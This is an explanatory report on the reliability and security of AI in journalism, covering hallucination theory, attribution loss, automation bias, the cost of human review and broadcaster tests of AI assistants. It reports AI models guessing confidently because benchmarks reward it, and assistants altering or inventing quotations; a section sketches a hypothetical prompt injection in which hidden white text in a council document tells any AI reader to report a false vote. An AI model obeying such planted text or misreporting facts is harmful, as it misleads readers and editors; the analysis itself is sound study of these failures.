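# The security and reliability of AI-based media systems and the risk of relying on them fully

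## What AI does in the media and what relying on it fully would mean

An AI-based media system is software that uses machine learning to gather, produce, check or distribute news, together with the workflow around it. News organisations use these systems to transcribe interviews, search documents, suggest headlines, translate articles and choose what each reader sees. *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a survey by the Reuters Institute, the journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found that 56% of 1,004 journalists used AI at work at least once a week. The fieldwork ended in November 2024, so the share has probably risen since.

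In most newsrooms, a journalist still reads AI output before it is published. A few outlets have dropped that step. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, reported that Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects in journalism, lists about 30 outlets worldwide that have built their whole workflow around AI. Some assign an editor to every story, and others leave almost everything to the software. The risk for the second group depends on what the software does at each step, and the steps differ considerably.

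### One story from the meeting to the reader

In a hypothetical case, a town council votes to postpone closing its public swimming pool, and a local reporter who missed the meeting has a recording of it.

A reporter who has recorded a public meeting starts by transcribing it with speech-to-text software. Transcription is the most common use of AI in British journalism, and 49% of the journalists in a Reuters Institute survey used AI for it at least monthly. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 works on AI and editorial authority, notes that the tools do well in English but sometimes struggle with other languages and with dialects. Software may also have pointed the reporter to the meeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's tool Scribe summarizes transcripts of public meetings, then scores and ranks each development for newsworthiness, according to OpenAI's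 *How news organizations are using AI*. OpenAI supplies the tool's underlying technology, so this is a vendor's description.

Next she needs to search the council's old budget papers. AI document search is a convenience for a story about one pool, but a large investigation can depend on it. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) recounts how Reuters reporters in Syria photographed tens of thousands of documents from the Assad regime's security forces. Their colleague Allison Martell built AI tools to translate, index and search the photographs, and the investigation exposed a plan to move a mass grave.

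A language model can then write a first draft from the transcript, or only part of the article, such as the headline. Of the British journalists, 10% used AI for first drafts at least monthly and 16% used it for parts of an article. The news site Axios has a tool, the "Axiomizer", that reviews a reporter's copy and suggests sharper headlines. Other models may summarize the article for the top of the page or translate it. Japan's Nikkei uses the translation service DeepL for its English-language output.

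AI can also help illustrate the pool story. Graphics teams edit images with the generative tools in Photoshop, and The Economist has used the image generator Midjourney in designing covers. Only 6% of reporters in the British sample generated still images with AI in a typical month. Synthetic voice can read the story aloud for people who would rather listen. Twipe, a publishing-technology company, describes a system called Videofy at the Nordic media group Schibsted that picks stories suited to video, generates the narration, assembles the clip and sends it to an editor for approval.

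After a story is published, recommendation software ranks it for each reader, using signals such as what that reader and similar readers have clicked on. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, over 62% of news organisations personalise content in some way.

The last step happens outside the newsroom, when someone asks an AI assistant, a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, what is going on with the pool, and the assistant writes its own version. The 2026 Digital News Report, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 10% use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's announcement. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news, but 17% of 18- to 24-year-olds use one for news, according to The Decoder's article on the same report, *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

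Each of these steps uses the previous step's output. If the transcript omits the word "postpone", the draft, the headline, the translation, the voiceover and the chatbot's answer can all repeat the mistake, even if the software for each of those steps works correctly.

### Templates and language models

Newsrooms automated writing long before ChatGPT, with a much simpler technique. The Associated Press's automated reports on company results are the standard example. Somebody writes a sentence with gaps in it ("*Company* reported a quarterly profit of *amount*, *up or down* *number* per cent on the year"), and the program fills the gaps from structured data, meaning a table in which every figure has a labelled place. An error in the table will appear in the story, and an error in a rule affects every story that uses it. But the program cannot make a kind of claim that nobody wrote a gap for,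 so by reviewing the template, an editor has in a sense reviewed all the articles in advance.

Nobody can review a language model's sentences in advance in this way, because they do not exist until the model composes them. The model treats text as a string of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the string and repeats the computation. After "The council voted to", the words "approve", "close" and "postpone" each have some probability, and the choice determines what the article says the council did. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its probabilities fit a vast amount of human writing, and further training pushes it towards answers that people rate as good. No step in this loop checks the finished sentence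 against the council's minutes. The model can therefore produce a hallucination, which is a statement that its sources do not support, written in the same confident tone as the rest of the text.

Developers' usual remedy is retrieval. A search program finds documents relevant to the request and copies passages from them into the model's input, with an instruction to answer from those passages. Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025), in *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, built a small system of this sort for reporters covering the war in Ukraine. At six every morning their program, TeleFlash, collected the past day's posts from more than 170 channels on the messaging service Telegram and kept those that matched a list of search patterns in English, Russian and Ukrainian. It then passed the matches to one of OpenAI's GPT models with instructions to summarise them, keep a neutral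 tone and avoid speculation. Every point in the summary carried a numbered link to the original post. The reporters had insisted on this in interviews; none wanted a system whose workings they could not inspect.

Retrieval helps because it puts the right words in the model's input, which makes them much more likely to appear in its output. But the model can still misstate a passage in its input, and the passage itself may be false. This second problem affects Telegram, where the reporters who valued its speed also described much of the content as unverified. Journalists can use the links to check, but in the TeleFlash pilot, which eleven journalists joined, those who opened the summaries often did no more than read them.

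### Reliability and security

The two gaps correspond to reliability and security. Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct output in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to deceive it. Security is how well the system and its data withstand attempts to manipulate, deceive or break into the system.

In the swimming pool example, suppose the microphone was poor and the transcript reads "we are closing" where the chair said "we are postponing closing". The model then drafts a fluent article saying that the council voted to close the pool, which is a failure of reliability. Now suppose the recording was perfect, but a campaigner had sent the council a consultation response containing a line of white text on a white background, which instructs any AI system reading the file to report that the council voted to close the pool. The reporter's software retrieves the file along with the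 other papers, and the model treats the hidden line as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it is a failure of security. Both failures put the same false sentence in print, and an editor who sees only the draft cannot tell which failure caused it.

Testing an AI system on a thousand ordinary recordings gives a fair idea of how often it will make accidental errors, but almost no idea of how often an attacker will cause them, because an attacker can choose the day, the topic and the document. Security also includes failures that don't affect the text. If a reporter's transcript names a confidential source and someone steals it from the transcription company, the source is exposed even if the published article is entirely correct.

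Someone who knows the story can catch at least the false sentence, however it arose, by reading the draft and calling the council clerk about anything surprising.

### How far newsrooms already rely on AI

Human review, often called a "human in the loop", is a check by a person who can change or stop the output before publication. Full reliance is publishing or acting on a system's output with no person checking it first. Newsroom use of AI has roughly four levels, from least to most automated: AI makes suggestions; AI drafts and a person approves; AI publishes and a person checks a sample of the output; AI publishes alone.

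Most current use falls under the first two. Scribe's rankings, the Axiomizer's headlines and the answers Guardian journalists get from an internal chatbot on the paper's archive are all suggestions. WAN-IFRA's *AI at work* (2026), from the world association of news publishers, likewise describes most adoption as simple tools that streamline tasks. Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April for *Future Newsrooms Study 2026*, which has the best figures. For transcription and translation, 68% of those who answered use AI as an assistant and 10% describe the task as "fully agentic", meaning roughly that the software does it by itself. For every other editorial task, the fully agentic share is 4% or less. The sample is not random, because the organisers recruited by email, LinkedIn and direct invitation. The answers also come mostly from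 editors and executives, who may not know everything their reporters do on deadline.

At the second level, the effort put into checking varies widely. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. Videofy's clips also go to an editor. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that a single reporter was behind more than 50 stories a day at the business news site, apparently with heavy use of AI. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story for everything, including the check. Formally, a person still checks the stories before they reach the reader, but it is hard to believe that this reporter can do so as carefully as the people in Norway.

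Clear cases of the third level are harder to find, perhaps because outlets seldom say how much they read after publication. Daily News, a platform that turns transcripts of public meetings into articles for local papers, comes fairly close. Its editors can make as many or as few decisions as they like and leave the rest to the software, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, so one paper could move between levels from day to day. The company scores every article after publication, but it uses an AI tool to do so. RuntimeWire, an American outlet described in Kahn's article, mixes the levels differently. Its founder, Ryan Merket, decides in advance what the software may publish automatically. For his biggest story, about OpenAI agents that had hacked another company, he spotted the disclosure himself and judged it newsworthy. The software cross-checked the records,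 and the first version was online about six minutes after he fed in the transcript.

At the top of the scale, 11 of the 45 Daily News papers are labelled as having no local editor yet. The Italian site Redazione Zero has none by design. As Kahn describes it, two AI agents gather the news each morning, the system selects and writes the stories, and separate AI verifiers block any article in which they detect an error. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, writes the rules but does not approve articles. He has also ruled out crime and court reporting and medical advice, which reduces the harm a mistake could do more than the chance of one. Outsiders cannot always tell where a site falls on the scale. *Crypto news sites using AI to produce content* (Roush, 2026), citing the trade paper Press Gazette, reports that the cryptocurrency site Decrypt had run 625 articles under the byline "Decrypt Agent"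 by 20 October, but readers cannot tell from the byline whether anyone read the articles before publication.

Large publishers have begun to try the top level on a small scale. In August 2026 the New York Times started showing some users AI summaries in its search function. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk*, citing the news site Semafor, reported that this was the newsroom's first test of AI text that no journalist or editor had checked before publication. The paper's union responded by asking for mandatory human control. Nobody can edit the answers of such a tool in advance, because it writes them only when a reader asks. Chris Moran of the Guardian gave a similar reason for not offering the public a chatbot, saying that its answers would draw on Guardian journalism but nobody would have commissioned or edited them. By this measure, AI assistants are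 the biggest case of full reliance, and the robot newspapers are a minor one.

The scale applies to individual tasks, not whole outlets. A reporter who pastes a quotation from an automatic transcript without listening to the recording of the meeting relies fully on the transcription software, even if three editors then approve her article, because none of them heard what was said. Accountability is also separate from review. Sorrentino and colleagues divide editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, the standing to say what is true, and responsibility for the outcome. Salmeri told Kahn that he is responsible but the system makes the decisions. This gives readers someone to complain to, which is useful, but it doesn't prevent a false sentence from being published.

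Judging his arrangement requires estimates of three quantities. Let *e* be the share of AI drafts that contain a serious error, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *h* the rate at which the reviewer introduces new ones. Without review, the outlet publishes errors at the rate *e*. With review, the rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + *h*, so removing the reviewer raises it by *ec* − *h*. As an invented example, suppose 5% of 200 daily drafts are faulty, and the reviewer catches six in ten of the faults and adds none. Review then reduces the number of bad stories from ten a day to four. If the reviewer is tired and catches almost nothing, removing her adds very few errors, and if *h* exceeds *ec*, removing her reduces them.

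None of these quantities is visible on the published page. An outlet can count its corrections, but it corrects only the errors somebody noticed, and an outlet without reviewers has fewer people to notice them. An attacker can also raise *e* on a chosen day. So what does a newsroom lose when it removes the human reviewer, and how could anyone know?

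## Why the systems err and why their errors are hard to catch

The risk of relying fully on AI-based media systems depends on which errors they make and how many of those errors a person can notice. Machine-learning theory explains much about the errors. Psychologists studied the difficulty pilots and plant operators have in noticing errors in automated systems long before newsrooms had language models.

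### One-off facts

A language model would make false statements even if every sentence in its training data were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave the best-known proof of this. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, and let the model sort them by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

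*writing errors* ≥ 2 × *sorting errors* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall. For birthdays *V*/*E* is tiny, since everybody has 364 wrong ones. *δ* is usually small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

A model that gives a false statement a high probability will sometimes generate it. A model can also err by giving true statements a low probability. Text it rates as improbable then makes up a real share of its training data, and if its probabilities are right overall, it will generate such text about as often. Most of that text is false, because there are far more ways to get a fact such as a birthday wrong than right.

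Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derived a second bound, which says that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. The bound is approximate because the theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the data grows. In this example, with *δ* at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with a hundred million training examples and under 8% with one million.

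Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as a likely place to find such one-off facts. The council's vote on the swimming pool may appear once in the model's training data, and if the meeting was last night, it does not appear at all. News consists largely of facts like this, so a newsroom tool depends heavily on retrieval, which puts the minutes into the model's input.

The proof assumes error-free training data, a single way of writing each fact, and a small *δ*. Real data contains errors, which should make the model err more. Only the assumption about *δ* can fail in a way that reduces errors, because training after the pretraining stage can change the model's probabilities. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, except for models that have only been pretrained. Their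 counterexample is a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. Such a program would be perfectly reliable but could not help report on a council meeting.

### Rewards for guessing

The proof does not explain why hallucination persists, since developers train models further partly to reduce it. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and developers consider such scores when they choose data, methods and finished models.

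OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

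Human raters are a second source of pressure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and this preference carries over to the program that scores a model's answers during training.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*), guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* at 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a one-point penalty rose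 from 5 to 28. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the instructions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

The experiment shows that common scoring discourages a fix, but not how much of today's hallucination the scoring caused. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the OpenAI analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but does not separate them by experiment.

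Tests that do penalise guessing provide some indirect evidence. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, introduced one called AA-Omniscience in November 2025, when all but three models were more likely to hallucinate on a hard question than to answer it correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model guesses at among those it does not get right. On the firm's current list, versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by a far smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. A model that small cannot store much knowledge, so the tendency to guess seems at least partly separate from the amount of knowledge.

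### Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that changing incentives can't remove the cause of these errors. A transformer, the design behind today's main language models, always computes a next token, and its internal numbers reflect which words occur together. In their view, nothing in it indicates when it lacks the facts to answer. They propose an outside program, the "Licensing Oracle", which compares each claim with a structured database and blocks any claim the database doesn't support. In their tests, it blocked every false answer.

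Refusals by gpt-5-thinking-mini appear to fall more often on questions it would have got wrong, which is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer has no basis for declining to answer. Had o4-mini declined at random until it answered only 48% of the questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did, it would have got about 12% of all questions right and 36% wrong. The newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong. It may be able to answer more questions correctly, but that would explain the whole gap only if it could answer nearly twice as many. Ackermann and Emanuilov regard refusal as just another learned pattern of words. Perhaps it is, but a newsroom can still use it if the model refuses mainly when its answer would be wrong. Their case for an outside check is stronger, but a database can confirm only what somebody has entered, which limits its use for journalism about recent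 events such as last night's vote.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) raises a more troubling objection by distinguishing calibration from discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to discard. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Published results on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

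Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a score of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it has to discard 52% of its correct answers, or 390 of the 750 it gets right in every thousand. At a score of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. If this is right, better scoring can change how often a model guesses, but it can't remove errors without losing many correct answers.

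The simulation covers answers from a model's memory, without search tools, and the published scores include older models such as GPT-4. Gemini 4's low rates could reflect better discrimination or more refusals, and the hallucination rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Yona and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the model answers but states its doubt, saying "I am uncertain" when it would probably give a different answer if asked again. This would help an editor decide where to look, but errors that the model repeats every time would carry no warning.

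### When every name and number is right

Summaries raise a different problem, because the facts are already in the model's input. The problem is attribution loss, an error in which a claim made by a named source is restated as plain fact. Suppose the council's finance director told the meeting that the pool "will never pay for itself". A summary may report that the pool will never pay for itself, without attributing the claim to the director. The subject is right, the wording is nearly exact, and any figures may be correct, but the newspaper is now stating as fact an opinion that a campaigner at the same meeting may have disputed.

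*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three AI tools with questions about 300 documents on the American legal fight over TikTok. The tools sometimes presented opinions as fact. For instance, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Sometimes the tools kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but left out who saw it that way. They also added descriptions that the documents did not support, such as that an article was for a general audience. Most of the errors involved no invented names or wrong numbers, though a few answers contained fabricated quotations. The sample was small and covered a single topic, so the study is better evidence about kinds of error than about their frequency.

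A plausible reason why attribution in particular goes missing is that a summary has to be short, and "the finance director told the meeting that" takes seven words without adding anything about the pool. Sentences without attribution are also common in the training data, so next-token prediction does little to prevent them. Hagar and colleagues make the related suggestion that language models flatten their source documents without conveying how well each claim is supported. This does not prove that summaries must lose attribution. An instruction to name the speaker of every claim may well reduce the problem, and a tool that links each sentence to a source passage at least makes missing attribution easier to find.

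The usual checks miss this kind of error, though. A program or a hurried editor can search the source for every name and figure in the summary and find them all. Hagar and colleagues consider such errors harder to spot than wrong names or dates because they sound plausible and fit the story a reader expects. To catch one, an editor must ask who made the claim, then check the recording or document.

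### What monitoring does to skill and attention

An editor who approves AI drafts all day does a job similar to running an automated factory. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with such jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an understanding of what is happening at that moment, which people build up by running the process themselves. The operator therefore has to deal with unusual failures with less practice than before.

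Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. When a computer bases a decision on more information than a person can follow, its supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge also saw a problem with later supervisors of automated plants, who would not have the chance to learn their trade by hand as the first ones had.

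The point about skill also applies fairly well to journalism. An editor who has followed council meetings for twenty years knows that a committee can recommend closing a pool but only the full council can decide it, so the draft's first sentence looks wrong to her at once. A trainee who has only ever approved drafts may never acquire that knowledge. Deskilling is the loss of a skill by people who no longer practise it because a machine does the task. Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) make the same argument in *The GenAI Catch-22* about Norwegian newsrooms, which rely on human expertise to supervise AI while their use of AI puts that expertise at risk.

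The argument assumes that monitoring replaces practice and that checking requires the skill lost without practice. A reporter who still covers meetings two days a week will probably keep her judgment, and comparing a figure with a budget table takes little judgment anyway. The point about vigilance applies less well to newsrooms, because an editor reads a new text each time instead of watching a dial and, unlike the operator of a failing plant, can usually hold a doubtful story for an hour.

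Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on it, many of them in flight simulators, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence. An editor makes an error of omission when she approves a faulty summary because the automatic check passed it. She makes an error of commission when she changes a reporter's accurate sentence to match the software's wrong suggestion, which adds to *h*, the rate at which reviewers introduce new errors.

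Parasuraman and Manzey explain both errors largely by attention. When people have other tasks to do, they look less often at whatever the machine seems to be handling well, and sometimes they look without taking in what they see. Poor monitoring occurs mainly under these conditions, and consistently reliable automation makes it worse. It affects experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor a warning reliably prevents it, so a newsroom should be concerned if its only safeguard is telling busy staff to check carefully.

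Still, it is sensible to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, and the research depends on an assumption about how much checking would have been right. Most of the experiments also involved instruments and alarms, not prose. Trials with reviewers would be needed to determine how far the effect extends to editors reading an article.

### Two checks in a row

Many newsrooms would respond to these problems by adding another check. In a hypothetical example, a publisher produces 200 AI summaries a day, 20 of them (10%) faulty. An automatic check stops half of the faulty summaries and no good ones. A reviewer then reads the remaining 190, of which ten are faulty.

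| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Faults the reviewer sees | Share she catches | Faults published per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check only | none | none | 10 |
| Automatic check, careful reviewer | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Automatic check, distracted reviewer | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Careful reviewer only | 20 | 80% | 4 |

The last row shows a danger of adding an automatic check. If the reviewer relaxes because she knows software has already checked the text, and her catch rate falls below 60%, the publisher prints more faults with both checks than with the careful reviewer alone.

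Even a reviewer whose attention never changes may catch fewer faults than the table suggests. The chance that a fault gets past both checks is the chance that the first misses it times the chance that the second misses it *given that the first already has*. Suppose that ten of the 20 faults are crude, such as a figure that is nowhere in the source, and ten are cases of attribution loss. Working alone, the reviewer catches all the crude ones and six of the others, or 80% of the total. If an automatic check first stops exactly the ten crude faults, she still catches six of the remaining ten and misses four. The publisher had multiplied 50% by 20% and expected only 10% of the 20 faults, or two, to get through. The automatic check saves some work, but four faults are published with or without it.

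Software and human checks can also catch more errors together than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. This happens when the software is good at tasks people find tedious, such as comparing forty figures with a table, so each catches errors the other misses. The combined result depends on whether both fail on the same stories.

Two copies of one language model are likely to make the same mistakes. Their training is the same, so they tend to rate the same sentences as likely. A misleading source passage or hidden instruction that affects the copy writing the text may also affect the copy checking it, if both read it. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that compares two answers from the same model, and their results give a rough idea of how much this kind of check can catch. By calculation from their published scores, it removed about two-thirds of the errors for GPT-5, Gemini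 3 Pro and Grok 4, and about one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. That reduction is useful, but in most of the remaining errors the two answers agreed, and a third copy would probably give the same answer.

A model from another company should be more independent, though perhaps not by much, since developers train on a lot of the same public text. Searching the transcript for each quotation and phoning the council clerk are checks that fail for quite different reasons than a model does. For an outlet such as Redazione Zero, where AI verifiers stand in for editors, the number of verifiers is therefore weak evidence of their reliability. The share of the writers' actual errors that they stop would be a more useful measure.

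### Whether the check is worth its cost

None of this proves that a newsroom should keep its reviewer. People make mistakes without AI too, and reviewing takes time away from reporting. If software made errors in 10% of summaries and a hurried reporter made them in 12%, a rule requiring review only for the software would be hard to defend on grounds of accuracy.

Finding a rare error may also cost more than the error itself. In the invented example, reading 190 summaries at three minutes each takes nine and a half hours. At £30 an hour, that costs £285 a day, or about £36 for each of the eight faults that a careful reviewer catches. If the software improves until faults are a hundred times rarer, she still reads almost as much but catches only one fault about every twelve days, at a cost of around £3,750 each. That is too much to spend on correcting a misspelt street name, but very little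 if it prevents a report from naming the wrong man in a murder case. If she also becomes less attentive as faults become rarer, as research on automation suggests she will, each fault costs even more to catch.

This calculation works best when errors are small and scattered. If one faulty setting can spoil every summary in a day, or an attacker can choose the story, the average cost of past errors is a poor guide to the cost of the next one. A sensible publisher might stop reviewing weather and sports results but still review crime stories.

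To settle the matter, a newsroom would have to measure its fault rate by type and seriousness, since a lost attribution and a wrong postcode should not count the same. It would also have to measure how many of the faults that get past the earlier checks the reviewer catches at her normal workload. An editor could slip known faults into the ordinary queue, count how many she stops, and remove the rest before publication. The editor should repeat this after some months, because the reviewer's skill and attention may both decline. The newsroom would also need to know how many errors she introduces, how long she takes, how much harm a published fault does, and its own error rate without AI.

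Rare faults take a lot of work to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in a thousand is faulty, a newsroom must thoroughly check about 3,000 typical summaries and find no faults. At 200 a day, it would need fifteen days of careful reading before it could justify stopping, and the result may no longer hold once the supplier updates the model.

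## Tests of how accurately AI handles news

A newsroom that doesn't have fifteen days to count its own errors can start with tests that others have run. The results of these tests differ widely, partly because the systems worked from different material. A model may answer from documents the user supplies, from web pages it finds, or from memory, and it can be good at one and poor at another. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a benchmark that scores each ability separately.

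### Journalists grade four AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Broadcasters could add local questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The main figures cover 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

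Journalists at the broadcasters graded each answer on whether it was accurate (including any direct quotations), whether the sources it cited supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant of its own, and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert. For each of these five criteria, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". They found a significant issue on at least one criterion in 45% of answers, and an issue of any severity in 81%.

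Sourcing problems contributed most to the 45%, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The journalists found significant sourcing issues in 31% of answers, significant accuracy problems in 20%, and a serious lack of context in 14%. A sourcing issue can mean that a true statement linked to a page that did not support it, or had no link at all. For an outlet that published such answers unread, the 20% is probably the better estimate of *e*, the share of drafts with a serious error.

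Gemini did far worse than the others, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the gap came from sourcing. Gemini had serious sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, while none of the others had them in more than 24%. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34%. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%. DW reported that Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, called the failings "systemic". That description fits the accuracy results, but Gemini accounted for more than half of the serious sourcing faults.

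Some of the errors were crude. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot at the end of May who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April, although Leo XIV had already succeeded him. Most editors would catch this error without checking a source.

The error in Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham is harder to catch. The BBC had quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, as saying that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The speaker and the sum are right, so checking names and figures would not reveal the error. A reader would have to search the BBC article for the quotation. The same answer also quoted a city council spokesperson in words that the BBC could not find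 anywhere. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them.

A timing error can matter as much as a false quotation. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after the courts cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun during his appeal. The BBC journalist who graded the answer thought it was unfair to the police and likely to bring a complaint.

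The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The four assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and disputed claims, all of which are common in news.

The broadcasters also opened each question with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few readers would type and which probably added to the sourcing faults. When Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked about the Pope, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. The graders had a stake in the outcome, since they work for organisations that lose readers to AI assistants and want regulators to act. That may have made them stricter in borderline cases, but the wrong Pope and the altered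 quotation were clear errors.

The graders assessed each of the assistant's answers unedited. This is the right test for members of the public, who receive answers the same way. For a newsroom with human review, it measures only the errors that reach the editor. The graders' success at finding errors also does not show how many an editor would catch, because finding errors was their whole task, and an editor on deadline has other work.

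### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had already run a smaller test in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists assessed answers to 100 questions about current news and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. The comparable figure in the 2025 study is 37%, which covers only the BBC's part, because the overall figure of 45% includes results from 21 other broadcasters.

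The BBC graded 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. With samples this size, chance alone would very rarely produce a drop of 14 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, although the BBC changed a few details of the method between rounds. The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker, because the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

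Problems with separating opinion from fact, which include attribution loss, fell from 12% to 3%, an encouraging drop. Serious lack of context fell from 22% to 13%. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems stayed at about 47%, while the rates for the other three assistants fell to between 10% and 15%.

Paid versions also made errors in 2024. In the first round, the BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the results were worse than in the second round, which used free versions. The rounds were six months apart, so this does not show that free versions are as good as paid ones. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

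The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the international one. Refusing is often wrong too, since most of these questions had good answers. Still, one BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had offered an explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

### Tests of newer models

Google has since released two further generations of models to replace Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced Gemini's answers in the 2025 study, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2. The study's error rates of 45% overall and 76% for Gemini are therefore out of date, because they describe products that hardly anyone now uses. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks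 that protect public service media* (2026).

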